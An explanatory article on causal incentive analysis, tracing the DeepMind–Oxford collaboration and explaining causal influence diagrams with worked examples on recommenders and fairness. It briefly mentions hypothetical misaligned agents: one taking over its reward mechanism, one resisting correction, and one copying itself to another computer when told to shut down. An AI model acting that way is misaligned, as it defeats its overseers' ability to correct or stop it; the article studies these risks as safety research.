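# Causal incentive analysis: how a research line shared by Oxford and DeepMind survived the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

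## What is causal incentive analysis, and who worked on it?

Causal incentive analysis is a method for using a diagram of cause and effect to work out what an artificial agent would gain by learning or changing some part of its surroundings. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) developed it from about 2019, mostly with AI safety in mind. A designer might want to know, before training anything, whether a system that screens job applicants would do better by using their ethnicity, or whether a system trained on rewards would do better by taking over the mechanism that issues them. Both examples come from one of the earliest papers, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019).

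An agent has an incentive, in the narrow sense used here, when its objective and environment together make something else useful to it. In the Atari game Pong, a program that maximises its score gains by sending the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, and by learning where those places are. Nobody wrote either aim into the program. Both follow from the scoring rule and the way the game works, and would apply equally to a human player. Incentives in this sense are not motives or feelings. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, by Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, also defines "agent" without relying on psychology, as a goal-directed system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. This definition includes animals and organisations as well as machines.

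Causal incentive analysis is attractive because it can predict a system's behaviour, though imperfectly, without examining its internals. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals, but they require a specified environment, since an altitude that is safe for a helicopter may not be safe for an aeroplane. The predictions depend heavily on the assumption that the agent is competent. Computing limits, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment also shape behaviour, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. An incentive is therefore a reason to expect a behaviour and guard against it, but whether a particular trained system behaves that way has to be checked empirically.

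### A diagram with three nodes

Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and wants the students' test results to be as good as possible. A crude causal influence diagram of this example has a square for the decision, a circle for its consequence, attendance, and a diamond for the lecturer's utility, the test results. One arrow runs from the square to the circle and another from the circle to the diamond.

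Every such diagram has these types of node. The agent chooses the value of a decision node. Utility nodes hold numbers, and the agent's goal is to make their expected sum as large as possible. All the rest are chance nodes, whose values depend on their causes and on luck. (The shapes vary a little: the 2019 paper has octagons for utilities.)

An arrow from attendance to test results means that changing attendance while holding the other variables fixed would, in at least some circumstances, change the results. Leaving an arrow out makes a stronger claim. Without a direct arrow from the decision to the results, for example, the diagram would mean that putting a lecture online affects results only through attendance. Carey and colleagues include that direct arrow, which seems right, because students may learn more or less from a lecture online than in person.

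Arrows into a decision, usually drawn dashed or dotted, instead mean that the agent knows the value of that variable when it chooses. Suppose the number of graduate students in the class affects attendance and the lecturer knows the number. The number then gets a solid arrow to attendance and a dashed one to the decision. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot know about it before deciding, so it gets only the solid arrow. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper get only the dashed arrow, because the lecturer has read them but they don't affect the class. Arrows may never form a loop, so the lecturer cannot consult the test results before deciding.

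An agent's policy is a rule that gives a decision for each thing the agent may observe. "Put the lecture online if the class has more than ten graduate students" is a policy, and so is "never put it online". Unlike an ordinary causal graph, the diagram leaves this rule blank. Filling in a policy makes the decision a variable like any other, so the expected utility can be calculated. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility, and there may be several optimal policies. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues connect the two kinds of graph with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between a physical stance, which treats a system as a mechanism, and an intentional stance, which treats it as pursuing goals.

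### Seeing a variable and setting it

The method depends on the difference between observing that a variable has some value and making it have that value. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* with a lawn sprinkler that is on 30 percent of the time. The grass is certain to be green if the sprinkler was on, and has a 30 percent chance of being green if it was off. These figures imply that the grass is green 51 percent of the time (0.3 plus 0.7 × 0.3), so a passer-by who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30 percent to about 59 percent (0.3 divided by 0.51). If the passer-by instead paints the grass green, the probability that the sprinkler was on stays at 30 percent.

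Painting the grass is an intervention, which Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal models, writes as do(grass = green). To calculate its effects, one replaces the rule that normally determines the variable with a constant and leaves every other rule alone. A table of how often each combination of sprinkler and grass occurs doesn't show which rule to replace, because the same table fits both "sprinkler first, then grass given sprinkler" and "grass first, then sprinkler given grass". To identify the rule, one also needs to know the direction of the arrow between the two variables.

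Information can travel both ways along an arrow, since wet ground is evidence of rain, but influence travels only forwards, since wetting the ground does not bring rain. What an agent would gain by seeing a variable is therefore a separate question from what it would gain by setting it, though the same diagram can answer both. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) settled on four concepts in *Agent Incentives*: value of information, value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives.

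An agent complicates predictions about an intervention, because it may or may not learn of the intervention in time to respond. If the gardener learns beforehand that somebody will treat the grass, he may change his watering policy; otherwise he keeps the old one. It is legitimate to ask about either case, and the predictions can differ.

Counterfactuals require more than interventions do, because they combine what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In another version of the garden example from the same introduction, it rains with probability 30 percent, the sprinkler runs whenever it is dry and never in the rain, and the grass is green exactly when it has rained or the sprinkler has run. Suppose the sprinkler is on today and the grass is green, and we want to know whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. Because the sprinkler is on, the probability of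 rain today drops to zero. We then keep the weather dry, switch the sprinkler off by intervention, and apply the rule for grass, which tells us that it would not have been green.

The reasoning works because all the chance sits in a background variable, the weather, which the actual and the imagined day share. Everything else follows from it by fixed functions. Pearl's name for a model of this form is a structural causal model. Carey and colleagues put decisions and utilities into it and called the result a structural causal influence model, or SCIM, which they pronounce "skim". It has four components:

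- a causal influence diagram in which each variable has finitely many values;
- a background random variable for every node;
- a function for every chance and utility node, which gives its value from its parents and its background variable;
- a probability distribution under which the background variables are independent of one another.

Decisions have no function until the agent supplies a policy. The policy maps the agent's observations and the decision's own background variable to a decision. The background variable allows the agent to randomise.

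The 2019 paper used conditional probabilities instead of functions. These are enough to make predictions from observing a variable or setting it, but they do not in general determine counterfactuals, and Carey and colleagues wanted one kind in particular, called a nested counterfactual. In the lecture example, it is the test result that would follow if the lecture stayed in the hall but attendance were whatever it would have been with the lecture online. Nobody could stage this situation, but it is well defined as a calculation, and it isolates the part of the decision's effect that runs through attendance. Much of the later work relies on nested counterfactuals.

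The extra power requires deterministic functions, which Hammond and colleagues concede are often hard to establish in practice. A reader of their post raised a more basic objection, that somebody must first divide the world into variables, and a machine might divide it differently. In the reader's example, a sprinkler should start only when a violet cube is on the lawn. The owner puts down a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue, which looks violet to him but not to the sensor. The authors' side granted that causal claims are relative to a choice of variables, and added that the same problem affects natural language and every other formal language. That seems a fair defence of the diagrams as a way for people to describe AI systems precisely, but it leaves the choice of variables to the analyst's judgement. A diagram that omits the variable through which harm occurs will make the system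 look safer than it is.

### Where the diagrams came from

Almost all of this apparatus predates 2019. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices under uncertainty, and the usual citation is to Ronald Howard and James Matheson in the early 1980s. Their diagrams already had decisions, chance events and arrows for information, but the other arrows stood for probabilistic dependence. According to Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 paper *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (posted online in 2013), decision analysts had generally avoided the word "cause" because it lacked a precise definition.

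Heckerman and Shachter use a bet on a fair coin to show why that was a problem. You call heads or tails. A diagram that shows only your call and whether you win, leaving out the coin, needs no arrow between them, because your chance of winning is one half whatever you call. Yet on any given toss, your call decides whether you win. To solve this problem, they defined a special class of diagrams in which fixing a variable's parents also fixes the variable, whatever the decision maker does. They named these "causal influence diagrams", a quarter of a century before the DeepMind paper.

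Heckerman and Shachter used the term in a weaker sense. For them, causes exist only relative to the available decisions, so a person's genotype has a cause only if gene therapy is one of the options. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues required every arrow to be causal, including those upstream of any decision. Incentive analysis needs this stronger sense because it is used to work out what an agent would gain from controlling things it may be unable to affect.

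Pearl supplied the interventions and the structural functions. The statistician Philip Dawid often gets the credit for joining Pearl's graphs to influence diagrams, and *Agent Incentives* cites his 2002 paper on the subject as a forerunner. His later *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) uses influence diagrams to represent causal problems and relates them to Pearl's graphs. Dawid's approach has graphs, interventions and decision nodes, but it avoids any mention of counterfactual quantities, as Shpitser (2022) points out in a published comment on it. Causal incentive analysis relies on counterfactuals, and in that respect it is closer to the work of Heckerman and Shachter. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), they argued that influence diagrams in a certain canonical form are as expressive as Pearl's structural equations and can answer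 counterfactual questions. Carey and colleagues say that both this canonical form and a construction in Dawid's 2002 paper anticipated their SCIM.

The newer research changed the point of view. A decision analyst draws the diagram to help a client choose well, while the AI researchers draw it to study an agent's choice. They assume the agent will choose well by its own standards and ask how its choice affects everyone around it. This appears to require causal arrows, since Carey and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Miller and others that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

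### The institutions and the question about them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects and the risks to them, including advanced AI. It closed on 16 April 2024. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, has belonged to Google since 2014 and was renamed Google DeepMind in 2023. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, its researchers (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) present causal influence diagrams as part of an effort to build AI systems that pursue their designers' intended goals. Most of the research came from the Causal Incentives Working Group, an informal group spanning FHI and DeepMind. By FHI's account, Ryan Carey of FHI and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the group in late 2020. Its other early members came from elsewhere in Oxford and from the University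 of Toronto. The group calls itself "a collection of researchers", and anyone with a related project can write to Everitt to ask to join its meetings.

The research continued after FHI closed, and the group appears to have had little left at the institute to lose by then. Carey had left FHI in July 2022, 21 months before the closure. A year after he left, the slides for *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) listed 13 members of the group. Five were listed under "Oxford", two under Google DeepMind, two under Imperial College London and one under each of four other universities. None was listed under FHI, though "Oxford" could conceal a tie to it. Joint authorship may still have protected the research, since the papers had authors at both institutions and one could continue the work if the other closed, but these dates make that explanation less clear.

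The research may also have survived for other reasons. DeepMind may have kept paying the people who did much of the work, and doctoral students in other Oxford departments had theses to finish whether or not FHI stayed open. Joint papers might even be a result of the research continuing, since people who keep working together tend to keep publishing together. No participant seems to have said publicly that joint authorship saved the research, so the case for it has to rest on who worked where, who paid them, and which papers appeared before and after April 2024.

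## How did the Oxford and DeepMind collaboration begin?

Researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and DeepMind were meeting every week by 2016, more than two years before any of them published a causal influence diagram. According to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*, they also held monthly seminars on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London, where each side reported its progress. At the most recent seminar covered by the review, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind outlined his research on models of agents. Owain Evans of FHI led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a proposal from Stuart Russell's group in which a machine helps a person while learning what that person wants.

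FHI and DeepMind were in contact by January 2011, when Demis Hassabis spoke for the newly founded DeepMind at FHI's first conference on AI, as Sandberg (2024) recalls in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. FHI hired its first technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Its members later began to publish regularly at AI conferences, partly because many practitioners doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. Joint research with a leading laboratory would also have helped to answer those doubts.

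By 2016 researchers at FHI and DeepMind had written papers together, the best known being *Safely Interruptible Agents* by Orseau and Armstrong. In an undated notice about the seminars, FHI also mentions a paper that Orseau wrote with Jan Leike of FHI, which won the prize for best student paper at a 2016 conference on uncertainty in AI. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, who supervised Tom Everitt's doctorate, was also a co-author. Leike soon left for DeepMind but stayed on as an FHI research associate.

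None of the research in the 2016 review concerns causal models of incentives. The seminars may have made the later collaboration easier, because they got safety researchers at the two places used to showing each other unfinished work, but the idea of using these models came from elsewhere.

### From Canberra to DeepMind

Everitt studied mathematics in Stockholm, taking a bachelor's degree in 2010 and a master's in 2013, then moved to Canberra for his doctorate. A Lifeboat Foundation biography from his student years lists several papers on how a very capable agent might go wrong. One was about wireheading, in which an agent takes over its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Another was about whether a rational agent would rewrite its own goals.

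A third paper, dated November 2015 in the MaRDI portal's record of Everitt's publications, *Tom Everitt*, extended causal and evidential decision theory to sequences of choices. Causal decision theory values an action by what it would bring about, whereas evidential decision theory values it by how good the news of having taken it would be. This resembles the difference between painting the grass green and finding it green. Everitt was therefore thinking about the difference between seeing and setting a variable, and about agents that interfere with their own rewards, well before he joined DeepMind.

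Everitt's thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (Everitt, 2019), dealt with machines that would match people across most intellectual tasks. UCL ELLIS (2022), a machine learning group at University College London, calls it the first doctoral thesis devoted entirely to the safety of such machines in a speaker biography. Everitt probably wrote that description himself, since speakers usually write their own biographies.

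He was already working with DeepMind researchers while writing his thesis. In 2017 he and Hutter published a paper on agents with a corrupted reward signal, together with Victoria Krakovna and two DeepMind researchers, Orseau and the company's co-founder Shane Legg. Carey and colleagues later named it among the studies they wanted to make more rigorous with causal diagrams.

It is hard to say when Everitt moved to DeepMind. An anonymous user of a Chinese developers' forum, 用户1908973 (2018), in *探讨AGI如何更安全的论文*, reposted a draft by Everitt and Hutter, dated 27 April 2018, that lists Everitt's affiliations as DeepMind and ANU. Less than a month later, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gave only the ANU address. A repost is weak evidence, but if the copy is faithful, Everitt had a position of some kind at DeepMind by spring 2018, before Ryan Carey became a research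 fellow at FHI.

The first causal influence diagrams in this line of research appeared in February 2019, in the paper on applicants' ethnicity and reward mechanisms described earlier. Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Legg wrote it, and the title page lists DeepMind as the only institution. Two companion papers followed that year. Everitt and Hutter wrote one on reward tampering, and Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Krakovna and Legg wrote the other, which used the diagrams to compare proposals for building safe AI. No FHI researcher co-wrote any of the three, so FHI can't be credited with starting the research.

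FHI researchers knew about the paper early. In the version of 9 September 2019, Everitt and colleagues thank 18 people, Carey first among them, for discussing the project or reading drafts. The list also includes Armstrong and Allan Dafoe, who ran FHI's programme on AI governance, as well as Leike and Daniel Filan, a former FHI intern. Because this version is a revision, the acknowledgements don't show whether Carey saw the paper before February or only helped to improve it afterwards.

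### How Carey joined

Carey came to the subject from medicine, and his curriculum vitae lists a medical degree from Monash University in Australia and a master's in bioinformatics from Imperial College London, which he finished in 2015. He was a research intern at FHI in 2016 and 2017, during the weekly meetings with DeepMind, and held a junior post at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California over the same period. His first listed paper on AI safety, from 2018, was about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the proposal Evans had presented at the seminar. The paper examined how a machine built this way might still be incorrigible, meaning it would resist correction by its operators.

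After an internship at OpenAI in 2018, Ryan Carey returned to FHI that November as a research fellow, three months before the DeepMind paper came out. He led the institute's AI safety team from 2019. On his Oxford statistics department page, Carey explains that he had long been interested in problems such as obedience and user manipulation, and had increasingly found causal models useful for describing them.

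He gave a talk called "The Incentives that Shape Behaviour" twice in 2019, at DeepMind's safety seminar and at a DeepMind workshop in Iceland. He also taught a class on incentives at one of Oxford's doctoral training centres. A paper with the same title as the talk followed in January 2020. Carey and Eric Langlois were joint first authors, and Everitt and Legg were the other two authors. Carey listed his affiliation as Oxford, and Langlois listed both DeepMind and the University of Toronto.

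The new paper partly criticised the old one. In 2019, Everitt and his co-authors had defined incentives by what an agent would gain if somebody gave it the power to set a variable, or to see it before deciding. Carey and colleagues point out that, under these definitions, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if it cannot bring this about, and a pilot has an incentive to observe the altitude even when the altimeter is broken. The resignation and the altitude reading would be useful, but neither affects what the program or the pilot does. Carey and colleagues concluded that the 2019 definitions overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour, and proposed two new definitions that count only what the agent can influence or respond to.

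Everitt and Legg co-wrote both the criticism and the paper it criticised, so this looks more like one project taking on new members who saw a flaw in it than a dispute between institutions. But the new members changed the project considerably, since their paper also introduced the structural causal influence model.

*Agent Incentives*, published in February 2021, combined the two preprints. It presented the older concepts under the names decision analysts had long used, value of information and value of control, alongside the two newer ones. Everitt, Carey and Langlois shared first authorship, followed by Ortega and Legg. The five are everyone who wrote either preprint, except Barnes. The title page gives a DeepMind affiliation for all of them except Carey, who is listed under the University of Oxford, with no mention of FHI.

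By then, other people at FHI were also using the diagrams, outside Carey's own projects. *Agent Incentives* cites a 2020 paper by Armstrong and others, and one by Michael Cohen and two co-authors on whether an advanced agent could be made unambitious. Sandberg counts Cohen among the FHI staff who briefed the UK parliament. Neither paper is on the Causal Incentives Working Group's list of its publications.

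### The founding of the group

FHI dates the group's founding to late 2020, and Carey dates it to 2021. The dates probably differ because the group was informal and had no staff or budget of its own to fix a starting date, and its first meetings may have come before anyone thought of it as an organisation. Carey began a doctorate in statistics at Oxford in 2020, supervised by Robin Evans, and his curriculum vitae lists the group under that doctorate instead of under his job at FHI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre based in Cambridge, describes him as an FHI research fellow, a doctoral student with Evans and a co-founder of the group. The group also needed no new posts, which may have helped because Oxford's philosophy faculty froze hiring at FHI in 2020.

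In its announcement, the Future of Humanity Institute credits the group with four papers since its formation:

- *Agent Incentives*;
- a study by Langlois and Everitt of how learning agents behave when somebody overrides their actions;
- a paper on diagrams with several agents, by Lewis Hammond, James Fox, Everitt, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge;
- the paper on reward tampering, by then accepted by the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

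Everitt is an author of all four papers, and Carey only of the first. The reward tampering paper has no author from FHI. The March 2021 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) lists DeepMind as the affiliation of all four authors, with ANU as a second one for Everitt and Hutter. The four authors thanked Carey, Armstrong, Cohen and the FHI philosopher Toby Ord for discussions and suggestions. Everitt and Hutter had circulated a two-author version in 2019, before the group existed.

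FHI attributed the four papers to the Causal Incentives Working Group and not to itself, which was reasonable because Everitt had co-founded the group. But anyone who took the list as a record of FHI's output would badly overestimate the institute's share. The group's own website even counts DeepMind's 2019 papers as its publications, though they appeared before the group existed. Each paper's author list is therefore better evidence of what kept the research alive than the group's name is.

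The collaboration seems to have grown closer after the founding. The next four papers on the group's list are a 2021 description of its software for analysing the diagrams and three papers for the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Carey and Everitt co-wrote all four. Unlike most of the earlier papers, these can accurately be called joint work by Oxford and DeepMind.

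### Who supplied what

DeepMind supplied the original idea and most of the salaried researchers. Everitt, Ortega, Legg, Kumar and Krakovna all published papers while working there, and the company gave Langlois an affiliation while he was at Toronto. Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, was an author of the first paper in 2019, the correction in 2020 and the combined version in 2021. This suggests that the project had support near the top of the company, though it does not show how much he contributed to the papers.

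FHI's main contribution was Carey, whom it paid to work on AI safety for nearly four years. It also provided colleagues who read drafts and, in the early years, half the seminars. Though perhaps small beside DeepMind's, FHI's contribution included the leading part in a paper that changed the definitions and, from 2021, a co-author for most of the group's output.

Much of what is regarded as FHI's side of the collaboration came from elsewhere in Oxford. Evans, who supervised Carey's doctorate, was in the statistics department. Hammond and Fox were doctoral students in computer science, where Abate and Wooldridge were professors. FHI ran a scholarship scheme for Oxford doctoral students from 2018, and Sandberg writes that it took in people from nearly every division of the university, so the institute and the departments overlapped. Even so, these supervisors had university posts that did not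 depend on FHI.

The Oxford researchers also took up problems that the DeepMind researchers had set aside for later. The 2019 paper was called "Part I" and promised a second part on diagrams with several decisions and several agents. The group's list has no Part II, but it includes the paper on several agents by Everitt and the four computer scientists, and one of the AAAI papers, by Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, on the value of information when there is more than one decision. Everitt contributed to both, but Hammond was the first author of the paper on several agents, and van Merwijk and Carey were joint first authors of the other. So the plan seems to have come from DeepMind, and people outside it did much of the work.

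The funding is harder to trace. Carey and colleagues acknowledge two sources in the 2020 paper. One is a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. FHI had won part of such a grant in 2016, according to its review for that year, so the money probably reached Carey that way. The other is Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. The form of the reference number suggests a doctoral scholarship, presumably Langlois's.

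FHI's largest funder was the foundation Open Philanthropy, not either of these sources. Sandberg reports that it gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and another £13.3 million in 2018. Carey became a fellow in 2018, so the grants may have paid his salary, but the 2020 acknowledgements do not mention them. DeepMind presumably paid its own staff. The paper that brought the two sides together had at least two outside funders, one of which was in Canada and had no evident connection with FHI.

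Sandberg's final report covers little of this. Its section on AI risk and alignment doesn't mention causal influence diagrams, Carey or Everitt. It describes ways FHI researchers tried to make advanced AI safe, such as isolating a system, making it indifferent to certain facts, making it correctable or interruptible, and having it learn human values. It also describes Eric Drexler's argument that useful AI need not be an agent with goals.

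The omission alone doesn't show much, since Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and he had to fit nearly two decades of research on the subject into about three pages. Still, the work on causal incentives fits poorly with his account of how FHI usually worked, which was to find a neglected topic, show that progress was possible and hand it over to others once it was established. Researchers at a company had already started this topic, and an FHI fellow joined them. A historian of FHI looking for fields it had founded could reasonably have passed over this one.

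Carey left FHI in July 2022 and went straight to a research internship at DeepMind, which lasted until October. He remained a doctoral student in Oxford. Everitt gave a talk at University College London on 26 August, and UCL ELLIS introduced him as a senior researcher who led a small DeepMind team working on causal approaches to the safety of artificial general intelligence.

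## How can an agent's incentives be read from a diagram?

*Agent Incentives*, which combined the two earlier preprints, uses four concepts to analyze a variable in a causal influence diagram. The variable has value of information if the agent would gain by seeing it before deciding. There is a response incentive if a change in the variable would change the agent's decision. The variable has value of control if the agent would gain by setting it, and there is an instrumental control incentive if the agent's decision affects its utility through that variable. The paper defines each concept exactly and gives a test for it that uses only the diagram's arrows.

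The definitions apply to a full structural causal influence model, with all its functions and probabilities. The tests use only the diagram, which many models can fit. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one of those models has it, even if others do not. Each test therefore needs proofs that it is sound and complete. A test is sound if no model that fits the diagram has an incentive the test rules out. It is complete if every incentive it does not rule out is present in at least one model that fits the diagram, so no sound test could rule out more from the diagram alone.

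All four tests assume a single decision, but this still covers cases such as supervised learning and the choice of one overall policy for a task with many steps.

### A recommender with invented numbers

This example is based on a diagram in *Agent Incentives*, with made-up figures. A recommender shows each user either moderate or extreme posts, and its utility is the number of clicks. Half the users start out moderate and half extreme. The recommender can't see their opinions, but it has a model that classifies them correctly 80 percent of the time. Extreme posts make a moderate user extreme with probability 0.5, and moderate posts don't change anyone's opinion. A user who ends up extreme clicks on an extreme post with probability 0.9, and one who ends up moderate clicks on a moderate post with probability 0.8. If the post doesn't match the user's final opinion, the probability of a click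 is 0.2.

In the diagram, arrows run from a user's original opinion to the model's classification and to the user's influenced opinion, which is their opinion after seeing the posts. A dashed arrow runs from the classification to the decision about posts. The posts affect the influenced opinion, and clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinion.

Of the users whom the model classifies as extreme, 80 percent are extreme. If the recommender shows them extreme posts, half of the other 20 percent become extreme too, which brings the total to 90 percent, and expected clicks are 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Moderate posts would yield only 0.32. For users classified as moderate, moderate posts yield 0.68 and extreme posts 0.62. The best policy therefore matches the posts to the classification and yields an average of 0.755 clicks per user.

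### Value of information

An observation is "material" if removing its arrow into the decision lowers the best attainable expected utility. The classification is material because without it, the recommender does best by showing everyone extreme posts, which gets 0.725 clicks per user, 0.03 fewer than it can get with the classification.

The same idea extends to variables the agent does not observe. A variable has value of information if adding an arrow from it to the decision would make it material. A recommender that could see original opinions would earn 0.85, so seeing them is worth a further 0.095. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, because an arrow from them to the decision would create a loop.

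The graphical test relies on d-separation, a rule for telling whether information can pass between two variables when one already knows the values of some others. One follows each path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The known variables block a path if any of these conditions holds:

- the path contains a chain (A → W → B) or a fork (A ← W → B) whose middle variable W is known;
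- the path contains a collider (A → W ← B), and neither W nor anything downstream of W is known;
- the path begins or ends at a known variable.

If the known variables block every path, they d-separate the two variables, and neither can carry any further information about the other.

Knowing the middle variable closes a chain or a fork but, surprisingly, opens a collider. Suppose two people each toss a coin out of your sight, and a bell rings if the coins match. Learning how one coin landed doesn't help you guess the other unless you also know whether the bell rang, in which case you can work out the other with certainty.

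Testing a variable X for value of information starts with adding an arrow from X to the decision if it is missing. The decision and all the agent's other observations are then treated as known. If these d-separate X from every utility node downstream of the decision, X is "nonrequisite" and can't have value of information. Otherwise, the diagram admits value of information for X. Other utility nodes don't matter, since the decision cannot affect them.

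Several earlier papers had proved that this test is sound. Completeness is harder to prove, because an open path shows only that utility may depend statistically on X, and knowing X might not help the agent choose. For example, if good weather made two holidays more enjoyable by the same amount, the forecast would predict your enjoyment without helping you choose between them. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors point out that a 1999 proof attempt by Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen left this gap, and they believe their own proof is the first correct one. They note that two other teams reached the result independently in 2020, after the 2019 preprint.

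Their proof builds a model in which the agent needs X to get the highest possible utility. In the simplest case, a hidden variable is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X copies it, and the agent's utility is the hidden value multiplied by its decision, which can be −1, 0 or +1. An agent that sees X can always get a utility of 1 by copying it, while one that doesn't see X gets 0 on average, whatever it decides. If the open path runs through colliders, each collider leads to an observation that shows only whether two neighbouring hidden values agree. The agent multiplies X by these observations to recover the value it needs. A model like this can be built for any open path, so if the test finds one, the arrows alone can never show that X is useless.

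### Response incentives and irrelevant links

A policy responds to a variable X if, for some setting of the background variables, an intervention on X changes the decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain that the intervention comes after the agent has chosen its policy, so the policy can't adapt to it.

The recommender's best policy follows the classification, so changing the classification changes the posts. Changing a user's original opinion would change the classification, which would in turn change the posts. Both variables therefore have a response incentive, even though the recommender never sees original opinions.

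A directed path from X to the decision is not enough to create a response incentive, because the path may end in an observation that the agent has no reason to use. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a university whose model predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the imagined population, race affects which school people attend, school affects the quality of their education, and education affects grades, but gender affects none of these. Given the school, every path from gender to the accuracy of the prediction is blocked, so the link from gender to the prediction is nonrequisite.

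Deleting all such links gives the "minimal reduction" of the diagram. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. The university's diagram admits a response incentive on race, because such a path runs through the school, but not on gender.

All the nonrequisite links can be deleted at once, because if d-separation shows that each of several observations is unnecessary given the rest, it also shows that they are all unnecessary together. If two thermometers always agree, each is useless to someone who can read the other, but throwing both away would be a mistake. The graphical test keeps both, because the arrows alone don't show that the thermometers always agree, and in some models that fit the diagram their errors are independent.

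This leads to the proof of soundness, which starts with any optimal policy, picks one possible set of values for the nonrequisite observations, and has the agent always act as if it had observed those values. The new policy does as well as the old one and ignores all nonrequisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to the decision, no change to X can affect what this policy does. The completeness proof reuses the plus-and-minus puzzle in a version where setting X to 0 removes the signal.

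If an agent has no response incentive on X, at least one optimal policy ignores X, but another optimal policy may still respond to it. Having a response incentive doesn't guarantee that the agent will respond as its designer wants, because the definition requires only that the decision change. For example, a designer would want an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, but an agent that copied itself to another computer when told to shut down would also be responding.

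### What this means for fairness

Response incentives are directly related to counterfactual fairness, a well-known standard that Matt Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if, for a person with given observed characteristics, changing a sensitive attribute such as race would not have changed the probability of each decision. *Agent Incentives* proves that every optimal policy violates this standard if and only if the sensitive attribute has a response incentive.

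Kusner and colleagues' graphical test checks whether a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. By that test, the university's model could be unfair with respect to either gender or race. The response incentive test shows that the model has an incentive to be unfair only with respect to race. *Agent Incentives* recommends withholding the school from the model, which removes the incentive. But this leaves gender as the model's only input, and since gender carries no information about grades here, the model could do no better than make the same prediction for everybody.

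The results are reversed for value of information. When the model sees an applicant's school, knowing their race as well would not improve its predictions, so race has no value of information. When the university withholds the school, race becomes useful, and a model that could infer it from some unexpected correlation would use it. In their 2020 paper, Carey and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which a system has an incentive to be unfair only if the sensitive attribute has both kinds of incentive. Under that rule, neither version of the university's model has an incentive to be unfair. The rule suits people who think a school is a legitimate basis for prediction even when race affects who attends it, but a diagram cannot show whether they are right.

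Carolyn Ashurst and others extended the analysis to cases where the training data are fair and the predictions are not. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022), they compare the disparity between groups in the training labels with that in a model's predictions, and call any increase "introduced" unfairness. It can arise when the model relies on a feature statistically related to the sensitive attribute.

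For example, suppose half the applicants in each of two equally large groups are qualified. In group A, all the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones pass a test. In group B, only half the qualified applicants pass and none of the others do. Across both groups, 75 percent of those who pass are qualified, compared with 25 percent of those who fail. A model that minimizes mistakes using only the test result will therefore accept everyone who passes and reject everyone who fails. It accepts 75 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B, even though the labels contain no disparity between the groups.

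Ashurst and her co-authors also show that the type of loss function, the formula that penalises errors in training, affects when a model has an incentive to introduce unfairness. In this example, a model trained to minimise squared error would output the probabilities themselves, and the gap between the groups' average scores would be 25 percentage points instead of 50. If this model were also given each applicant's group, there would be no gap, so hiding a sensitive attribute can make predictions less fair.

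### Value of control

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could attain higher expected utility by choosing both its policy and the rule that determines the variable than by choosing its policy alone. The new rule may use only the inputs available to the original one, which are the variable's parents in the diagram and its background variable.

The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. Without one, setting X could not affect utility. The path may run through the agent's own decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who waters his lawn according to the weather forecast. He would gain by controlling the weather, which affects the grass, and also by making the forecast more accurate, which would improve his watering. He would gain nothing by controlling whether his newspaper arrives, even if he notices it each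 morning. The only path from the newspaper to the grass goes through an observation he has no reason to use, and the minimal reduction leaves that link out.

Proving completeness again requires constructing a suitable model. If the path avoids the decision, each variable along it can copy the one before, with X starting at 0 and the agent able to set it to 1. If the path runs through the decision, X can start at a value that destroys a signal the agent needs, so that resetting X restores the signal.

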